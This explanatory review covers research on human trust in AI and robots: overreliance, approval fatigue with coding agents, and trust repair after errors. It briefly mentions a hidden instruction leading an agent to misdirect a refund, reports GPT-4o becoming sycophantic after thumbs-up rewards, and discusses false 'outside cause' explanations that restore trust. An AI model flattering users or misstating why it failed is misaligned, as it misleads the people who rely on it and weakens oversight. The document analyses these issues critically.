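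Guo found no clear difference between human and machine on competence, the measure closest to confidence in a forecaster. The sample was small, and all participants were between 18 and 27. A friendly robot that gives building instructions is also very different from a statistical forecast, so the thesis doesn't refute the 2015 finding. It does make it hard to believe that people judge all machines more harshly than humans.

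Seeing a machine's results can even increase trust. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. Participants made their own estimate, saw an AI system's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some of them also learned after each couple what had really happened. The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice:

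weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's prediction − first estimate)

If someone's first estimate is 40%, the AI's prediction is 80% and their final estimate is 60%, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the prediction gives 0, and moving away from it gives a negative number.

People who learned the real outcomes gave the AI's predictions more weight on average, even though the outcomes also revealed its errors. The researchers chose a task on which AI does better than people, so participants were likely to see more good predictions than bad ones. But when someone had followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate was better, they trusted the AI less on the next couples and often moved their estimates away from its predictions. Others moved their estimates further than the AI recommended. As a result, the extra trust did little to improve participants' accuracy.

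Ahn and colleagues let people follow the AI's advice partway. This may explain why people kept using it after seeing errors, since a user who can correct a machine has less reason to abandon it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly.

People may also trust a machine more than a person at first and still lose that trust quickly. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that 189 participants initially preferred algorithmic financial advisors to human ones. In a second experiment, with 294 participants and three rounds of advice, a single error substantially reduced trust. This seems to conflict with the betting game, in which one confident error had no clear effect, but the players in that game had already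 seen ten normal questions, while one error in three rounds is a large part of what a user knows about an advisor. Losing savings is also more worrying than losing 10 cents.

People can lose others' trust even when someone else corrects their mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human advisor. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor didn't notice at first. Either the advisor then found the problem in a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it. The AI checked the schedule automatically in some versions and only at the advisor's request in others. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

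Participants who had seen the advisor's mistake rated the advisor as less expert, less honest and less caring, and were less willing to use that advisor again. They didn't trust the AI more for catching the mistake. How the AI became involved made no significant difference, though the loss of trust in the advisor tended to be smallest when the AI checked automatically.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human advisor responsible for the result, however much the AI contributes. A simpler explanation may be that the AI's effect was too small to detect. In the memory test, a correct recommendation added less than 2 points out of 100. If one correct action has as small an effect here, 109 people in the AI conditions would probably be too few to detect it. Because the AI was always right, the experiment can't show how students would have reacted if the AI had made the mistake.

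These experiments support the claim that visible errors make people less willing to use a machine, but they give much weaker support to the claim that people punish machines more than humans for the same error. None of the later studies repeats the forecasting tasks from 2015, and results on the second claim seem to depend on the kind of machine, how much people trusted it at the start, and whether researchers ask about its competence or about trust in general.

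### Attacks and accidents

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Dhuliawala and colleagues, and Guo, the machine made mistakes without anyone attacking it. The results therefore can't show whether people would react differently if the airline's agent paid their refund to a stranger because of a hidden instruction rather than a bug.

When an attacker causes an AI agent's error, customers might blame the attacker and excuse the agent, much as they might excuse a cashier who was robbed. They might instead decide that an agent is useless if strangers can give it orders, however accurate it is otherwise.

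Until the airline fixes the problem, an attack is a better reason to lose trust than a random fault, because the attacker can repeat whatever worked. After the fix, the old attack is weaker evidence that the system will fail again, although a new attack might still succeed.

To test how people react, researchers could show everyone the same error with the same loss, and tell some participants that a bug caused it and others that an attack did. They would also need to vary whether the company had fixed the problem, because participants might otherwise assume that a fix was more likely in one case than in the other. In the Beta model, the cause would change the failure weight, w_f. If people halved w_f to 25 for an attack, a failure after ten successes would lower trust to 0.80, and eight more successes would restore it. If they doubled w_f to 100, trust would fall to 0.67, and restoring it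 would take 30 more successes.

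## Continued reliance on a system that is failing

In most experiments on trust after an error, people learn that the machine was wrong, but ordinary users often never find out. The airline's staff noticed the double refunds after two days, but if the agent had overpaid each customer by $3, it might have continued for months.

In the Beta model, errors that nobody notices count as successes. Suppose a system is wrong 30% of the time and its users notice only one error in five. They see it fail 6% of the time and succeed 94% of the time, so with the earlier weights of 50 for failures and 20 for successes, their trust settles at 18.8 ÷ 21.8 = 0.86. If another system is wrong only 10% of the time but its users notice every error, their trust settles lower, at 0.78.

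### Why errors go unnoticed

Checking takes time whether or not it finds an error. If verifying an answer takes two minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a user spends 40 minutes for each error found. If one in 100 is wrong, each error takes more than three hours to find. Checking a reliable system less often therefore makes sense, but a user who does so is less likely to notice when it gets worse.

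Suppose someone gets 50 answers a week, 2% of them wrong, and checks half. They find an error about once every two weeks. Over the following year they relax and check only one answer in ten. Then an update raises the error rate to 10%. They still find an error about once every two weeks, so nothing seems to have changed.

People who check only the answers that look wrong will catch a garbled sentence or a program that crashes, but they can miss a false statement, because a language model can write it as fluently as a true one. Users who can't do the task themselves have the most to gain from the system and are also the least able to recognize a bad answer.

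People can also miss a system's failures because their attention lapses. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, gives a second-hand account of older research on automation. In experiments by Norman Mackworth between 1948 and 1950, people who watched for rare signals got much worse at spotting them within half an hour. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without it missed 3% of the same problems.

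### The robot in the smoke

People sometimes keep relying on a machine after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. A few minutes later, a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they came in. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the route they knew.

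Inattention can't easily explain this, since the participants had watched the robot go wrong. They may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room but good at finding a fire exit. They may also have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm, so following the robot wasn't much of a risk. The sample was also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just performed badly, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 people in that group would follow it.

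Some of the same researchers later found a different pattern. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose in each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. Those whose robot did badly reported about half as much trust in it, and people's trust was closely related to whether they used the robot again. A maze on a screen is less frightening than a smoky corridor, and it forced people to make a decision about the robot, whereas in the corridor they could just follow it. The evacuation result shows that people can follow a machine they have seen fail, but it doesn't show that this is usual.

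### Misleading confidence scores

Users can also make mistakes by believing a system's reports about itself. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked people to decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

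In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers, filled in a questionnaire about the AI, and then did 30 more tasks. In the second, another 126 people got help during the practice. They read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, found out after each task whether they had been right, and saw the overall results at the end.

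The table shows the results. "Misuse" refers to accepting wrong advice and "disuse" to rejecting correct advice.

| Average confidence | Help in practice | Recognized the problem | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
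| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 26% to 29% recognized the problem, slightly fewer than would have by guessing randomly among the three possible answers. The practice tasks probably gave them too little evidence, so they weren't necessarily careless. A 70% accurate AI gets seven of ten practice tasks right, and an 80% accurate one gets eight. Nobody could reliably detect a difference of one task, especially without knowing the right answers.

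The help made people aware of the AI's overconfidence and reduced misuse from 41% to 32%. But it also raised disuse from 73% to 80%, so accuracy didn't improve significantly. Participants came to distrust the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores. Their trust in the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before.

These rates are more useful for comparing groups than as literal shares of advice. People who did the task alone were right about 65% of the time. If participants had rejected 73% of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes, the AI could have raised their accuracy by at most about 9 points. In the well-calibrated group, it raised accuracy by 11.9 points.

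### A small test of faults during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust during use. The software estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is and how much the user trusts it, each from 0 to 1, and shows a warning if the gap is too large. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, across 144 recorded steps in total. A hidden researcher sometimes planted flaws in the answers.

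The estimate of the user's trust didn't change after 16 of 25 such faults. The standard warning, "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes," also made no difference on 21 of the 26 steps where it appeared alone and the user seemed to trust the chatbot too much. The user's trust did fall on three of the nine occasions when the chatbot corrected itself. Ding and colleagues suggest that the correction may have revealed a flaw the user had missed.

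Each scenario had only five participants, and the researchers say the results describe their software and can't support conclusions about users in general. The measurements are also rough. About 85% of the trust estimate depended on whether the user accepted the latest answer, so someone who became more wary but still accepted it would barely have changed the estimate. A researcher decided how serious each fault was, and some may have been too minor to justify losing trust. With the settings used, the software would have called for action on 72% of steps, frequently enough for people to start ignoring it.

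### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide evidence from real work. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people click "approve" so often that they stop reading.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every request and rejects only the harmful commands would approve 99.9%. Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though they may have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a single command.

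A better test is to plant an error and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that evaluates each action in place of the user.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
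| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so adding a tester behind auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

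The testers worked in a test environment on projects that weren't theirs, so a mistake would have done them little harm. People protecting their own database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans, which lets customers run agents for longer. Still, the drop over a session is what you'd expect from the older research on attention.

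Many users had already stopped approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's 2026 study of how much independence people give its agents. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

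Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that part of the increase may come from people changing the default setting, manual approval, to suit themselves. People who find an agent unreliable are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

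The explanation is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of attention. Suppose ten of 1,000 steps are harmful. A new user interrupts 50 steps and rejects eight of the harmful ones when asked for permission. An experienced user interrupts 90 steps, mostly to change the instructions, and stops only three harmful ones. These users would fit Anthropic's figures, even though the experienced user supervises much less effectively. To tell whether experienced users are complacent or are checking at better moments, researchers need to know what share of harmful steps each group stops.

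Stepping in later also doesn't help when an action can't be undone. But if people who approve each step notice only a small share of dangerous commands, they lose little protection when they stop approving each one.

### Reviewing an agent's code

Programmers usually have another chance to catch mistakes when a colleague reviews a proposed change, known as a pull request. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they did 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

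Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval of the agents' changes better than justified trust. The proposed changes were not getting smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since their approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Approval also rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the cause.

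The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers who approved more also commented less, but better code would produce the same pattern because it gives reviewers less to comment on. Reviewers may also have learned with experience which tasks to give an agent, which would have improved the code they received. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the extra approvals were deserved.

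### Use and trust in developer surveys

Surveys show that people can use a system more while trusting it less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

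Use of AI can rise while trust in it falls. A developer may use an assistant because it saves an hour of typing, even if correcting the result takes 20 minutes. Someone whose employer expects them to use AI may have little choice. People who started using AI in 2025 may also have been more sceptical than earlier users, so average trust could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

In the latest results, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), people said when they trust AI output at work.

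| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust in AI and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87%. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 figure measured trust in the accuracy of AI's output, while the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work. Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to risk. By their standard, even the most popular answer, which involves verifying the output, hardly describes trust, because people who verify the output are relying on their own check.

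Use of AI keeps growing despite its failures. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Developers seem to keep AI away from the riskiest work, since only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Libnanews' *Developers* points out that Stack Overflow recruited the 30,903 volunteer respondents through channels such as its own site and mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general.

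Developers may trust output that is easy to verify without verifying it. The Claude Code testers could have read every command, but most approved a dangerous one.

### Reducing overreliance

The CRiDiT sessions suggest that general warnings do little. More specific help can reduce overreliance, but it may also lead people to reject good advice. How much this matters depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong answers that users accept by ten percentage points and raises the share of correct answers they reject by seven, roughly the changes that Li and colleagues found. With 1,000 answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, users accept 30 fewer wrong answers and reject 49 more correct ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, they accept ten fewer wrong answers and reject 63 more correct ones. The warning is then worthwhile only if accepting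 a wrong answer does at least 6.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people wait for the AI's answer or give their own first. It reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. It is also only a partial remedy, since Li and colleagues had everyone answer first and the overconfident AI still misled them. If writing down an answer takes 30 seconds, someone who consults an assistant 40 times a day also loses 20 minutes.

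Companies can instead have software handle routine checks so that people make fewer decisions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. Auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

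For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects that later emerged. They haven't tested these measures, but an employer could do so by planting harmless errors in the work and counting how many each reviewer finds. Planting 20 errors a month would take less than two hours if each took five minutes to deal with. Ordinary approval records can't provide this information, because a missed error and a correct answer both appear as approvals.

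## Repairing trust after an error

If the airline's staff still spend two minutes checking each of the 920 daily refunds after engineers have fixed the agent, they lose almost 31 hours a day that the agent was supposed to save. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot*, Lionel Robert, who studies trust in robots, warns that employees may also work around a robot, to the detriment of their own performance.

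A good repair would shorten this period of needless checking. But the same words could persuade people to trust a system that still has the fault, so a rise in trust alone doesn't show that a repair helped.

### Six ways to respond

Suppose the airline's agent refunds a customer $150 instead of $300.

| Strategy | Example | Intended effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got your refund wrong." | Sees regret and forgives the error |
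| Explanation | "I used last year's fare." | Understands the cause |
| Promise | "I'll get it right next time." | Expects better behaviour |
| Denial | "The mistake wasn't mine." | Blames someone or something else |
| Compensation | The missing $150 and a $20 voucher | Ends up with no loss |
| Announced correction | "Engineers have replaced the fare table." | Believes the cause is gone |

Most strategies for repairing trust work by changing what the user believes caused the error. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing the user. A denial moves the blame elsewhere. Promises and announced corrections both present the fault as temporary. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) points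 out that a promise is about future behaviour, which is uncertain, while a correction is about a technical change. Compensation can leave the user's view of the cause unchanged.

Real messages often combine several strategies, and people seem to like that. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) found that 162 participants generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation over routine or purely sympathetic ones, although they sometimes favoured sympathy when the chatbot had given a biased answer. People may prefer a message without trusting the chatbot that sent it.

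### A small effect on average

*Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, combined 22 studies of robots with 3,763 participants. Every study included a group that received no attempt to repair trust. Repair had a statistically significant but small effect overall, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Apologies and explanations worked best.

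Studies of trust repair need a comparison group that gets no repair, because trust often recovers by itself. Suppose an error lowers trust from 80 to 60, the robot apologizes and completes five tasks correctly, and trust rises to 72. If trust also rises to 70 among people who got no apology, the apology added only 2 of the 12 points, and the other 10 came from the later successes or the passage of time.

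A "small" effect is conventionally about 0.2 standard deviations. If repair has an effect of that size, a random person who received a repair message will report more trust than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect is "not practically meaningful" and that researchers need to change direction. That may be too harsh on the better strategies, since the average includes strategies that don't work.

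A small effect would also explain why individual studies disagree. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged it. The 22 studies in the meta-analysis had an average of 171 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

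### Repeated mistakes

In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust afterwards with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. World Economic Forum (2023) reports that after the third mistake, none of these strategies had fully restored how trustworthy participants found the robot. By then, denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well.

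*When Robots Say No* (2025) cautions that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. Full recovery is also a strange goal, because someone who trusts a robot as much after three mistakes as before the first has learned nothing from them. It would be more useful to measure how quickly trust returns once the mistakes stop, but an experiment that ends soon after the third mistake can't show this.

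Promising not to repeat an error is risky when the fault may return. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. This makes sense, because the second error shows that the fault remains and that the robot's assurances are unreliable.

Compensation may repair trust better than other strategies when errors recur. In the online experiment in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and sent a repair message each time. Compensation was the most effective strategy, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or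 compensation did. Compensation such as a voucher doesn't make the system more accurate, and it costs the company money each time, so a company whose system often fails can't offer it as freely as an apology.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressive apologies made users feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Optimistic participants tended to accept a single error whether or not the robot apologized, while pessimists cared more about seeing it correct the mistake. After only two errors, people were less willing to give the robot another task. The paper therefore recommends combining apologies with corrective action, such as having the robot ask a person for confirmation after repeated errors.

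### When to speak up

*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings about trust repair in virtual settings, such as chatbots, also hold when people work on a physical task. Participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a large language model. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Speaking up early also tended to work better than waiting, though this result was less certain.

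An early warning about a wrong LEGO instruction leaves the builder with fewer bricks to take apart, so participants may have been rewarding the assistant for saving them work. An assistant can admit only the mistakes it has detected, and the ones it misses are more dangerous.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that people consistently gave higher ratings to robots that showed full or partial awareness of a failure, especially when the robot had failed to grasp an object or made a bad plan.

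Earlier research on evacuation robots seems to contradict the advice to repair trust early. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it tried to repair trust after its mistake than if it waited until the emergency. The two results may be compatible. A LEGO builder has to use the assistant's next instruction almost immediately, so an early message arrives just before the next decision. In the evacuation, an early message came well before people had to choose whether to follow the robot, and by then they may have been giving it little thought.

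### Stated trust and continued use

Most repair studies ask people how much they trust the machine. Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche also looked at whether people kept using it. In their online experiment, 261 participants dealt with a chatbot that made a simulated error and then tried one of four strategies:

- It apologized.
- It asked the user where it had gone wrong.
- It gave a "local explanation", which shows how much each part of the user's message affected the answer.
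- It offered "counterfactual options", a choice of alternative answers.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* illustrates what a local explanation could look like. In the example, the word "jeans" has a score of +0.78, "missing" +0.65 and "cap" −0.13, so a customer can see that the chatbot gave the most weight to "jeans".

The two humanlike strategies (apologizing and asking) and the two explanatory ones restored stated trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the explanatory ones.

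However, the extra use may not come from trust. Three buttons with alternative answers give people an easy way to continue, whatever they think of the chatbot. Higher use is also an improvement only if the chatbot's next answers are good enough to justify it.

The conference paper *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) found that apologies, local explanations and counterfactual options all increased trust compared with no repair, but asking the user questions did not. Repairs that the chatbot made alone worked better than those that needed the user's help, perhaps because customers who have just received a wrong answer resent having to find the mistake as well.

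### An error or a choice

An explanation can reveal whether a machine caused harm because it failed to notice a risk or because it noticed the risk and accepted it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues compared these two faults in a computer game that simulated a military mission.

In the game, 44 students followed a partner who was supposed to guide them around explosives. Half had a human soldier as their partner, and half had a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner later explained why.

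Each student played two missions and heard a different explanation in each. In one, the partner admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, the partner said the quickest route had been a deliberate choice because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether the partner had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether the partner followed acceptable principles).

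| Rating | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The partner's perceived benevolence recovered completely, and its perceived integrity almost completely, when it blamed an error. When it admitted a choice instead, perceived integrity barely changed and perceived benevolence fell further. The students held the choice against the partner even though it was consistent with their mission, which was to search the area quickly as well as thoroughly.

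Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery in trust could have come from walking on without another explosion. That can't account for the difference between the explanations, because the missions followed the same timeline. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and the robot, but with 22 students in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Neither explanation gave the students much reason to feel safer. If the sensor was too weak to detect one explosive, it will probably miss similar ones, yet the students' rating of the partner's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after they heard about the weak sensor. Their lower benevolence rating after hearing that the partner had chosen speed over safety was arguably more accurate, because the partner is likely to make that choice again. The explanation that failed to repair trust may therefore have been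 more useful for judging how much trust was warranted.

### An update that changed nothing

Pareek and colleagues showed that a repair can raise trust even when the AI system hasn't improved. In their study, 300 people judged an AI system's identifications of pictures. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and participants could easily tell when the system got these wrong. Others were unfamiliar, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or an invented shape called a "scleratice".

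The researchers simulated the system, so they could decide when it made mistakes. It was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw either an apology, a denial, a promise, a message that the system's model had been updated, or nothing. Each of these five groups had 30 people for each type of picture.

During the bad phase, average trust on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The table shows how much higher or lower final trust was than in the group that saw no message, after adjusting for earlier trust. All but the top row are calculated from the pairwise differences that Pareek and colleagues report.

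| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

After the update message, trust was higher than before the errors, although the system was only as accurate as in the first phase. The promise had no effect on trust. Denial left trust about as low as in the phase when accuracy dropped, even though accuracy had returned to 80%. Several participants thought the system was trying to deceive them.

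The evidence for apologies is weaker than Pareek and colleagues suggest. They rank apology second, but they report a significant advantage for it only over denial. With 30 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and an apology's benefit over silence is probably much smaller.

Some recovery after the update message was reasonable. If engineers really have replaced a model, its old errors are weaker evidence about the new one. The Beta model, with the earlier weights and starting values, gives an idea of how much recovery this justifies. A user who learned every result and counted all 30 trials would end with a trust of 0.41, while one who believed the message and started afresh after the first 20 trials would end at 0.63, the same level as after the first phase. Believing that the system had been replaced therefore explains a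 full recovery to that level, but not a rise above it.

To trust the system more, participants had to assume that an updated model would be better than the original. One participant said they assumed this, which was reasonable given the message. But the message was false, because there was no model to update. By Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition, the extra trust was unwarranted because it came from an announcement rather than from anything the system could do.

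People in this experiment could test the claim on familiar pictures, and some said the message restored their trust only because the system then did better. Customers who can't judge any of a system's answers have no way to check such a claim. A real update can also make a system worse, as happened when one made GPT-4o flatter its users.

The survey took a median of 14 minutes, so it can't show how long the extra trust would last. The researchers also compared the messages using a trust questionnaire rather than how often people followed right and wrong advice.

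### Blaming an outside cause

Pareek and colleagues think the update message worked partly because it shifted blame from the system to faulty software or training data. They cite a study by Kim and Song in which apologies that blamed outside causes worked better for machinelike agents, while those that accepted the blame worked better for humanlike ones.

Outright denial is less promising. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites studies in which apologies that accepted the blame did better than denials, and denial sometimes did worse than no attempt at repair. Denial may fail where an external explanation succeeds because denial leaves the error unexplained. One of Pareek's participants asked who was to blame if the system wasn't.

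Given these findings, a company that tests several messages and keeps whichever one raises trust most could end up blaming "a temporary network problem" for every error, without anyone deciding to lie. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

Errors often do have outside causes. Databases return old fares and connections time out, and a customer who knows this can predict when the next error is likely. Suppose an airline's AI agent makes 25 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, and 20 of them are among the 50 refunds for group bookings. Staff who have time to check only 50 refunds could find 20 of the 25 mistakes by checking the group bookings.

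| What the staff hear | What they check | Mistakes they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 refunds at random | About 1 |
| "The agent misreads the rules for group bookings." | The 50 group bookings | 20 |
| "The bank had a problem, which is now over." (false) | Nothing | 0 |

The false explanation might restore the most trust, but all 25 mistakes go uncaught. The true explanation may lower trust in the agent's handling of group bookings, as it should. Kox and colleagues likewise note that an explanation can reduce trust by making a partner's limits clear, which may help people judge the partner more accurately.

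An explanation that blames an outside cause can also be true but incomplete. It is fair only if it mentions any weakness in the system that allowed that cause to do harm. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send a refund to a stranger, the airline can honestly blame an attacker, but customers also need to know that the agent can mistake a stranger's text for a legitimate instruction, because that weakness will remain after this attacker has gone.

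Apologies raise a different ethical problem. Some of Pareek's participants regained trust because the system seemed to regret its errors, although it was only displaying a prepared message. Others dismissed the apology because an AI has no feelings. An airline could avoid the pretence by apologizing in its own name. Customers would then also know who is responsible for the money.

If a language model writes the explanation for a wrong payment, it may hallucinate the reason too. It would be safer to base the explanation on the airline's records of which fare the agent looked up and when.

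## Public trust after AI incidents

An airline customer can see whether the missing $150 arrives after the apology, but someone who only reads about the mistake in the news has to judge the airline by its own account, what regulators do and how the mistake became public.

Few people are present when an AI system fails. An opinion essay in IPS Journal argues that public trust therefore depends less on technical knowledge than on whether people think a technology is safe, useful and responsibly managed, and on their confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate it. One of its examples is genetically modified food, which about 88% of scientists in one survey considered safe. The share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. Public trust can fall without a technology getting any worse, and it can last through failures that people don't hear about.

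When an AI system fails, how soon the company discloses the failure is evidence of how candid the company is. Suppose people think a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid company announces 90% of its incidents within a week while a secretive one announces 30%. If an incident comes out months later, the chance that the company is candid falls from 50% to about 13%. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so a late report of a minor incident can damage a company's reputation for candour as much as a late report of a serious one.

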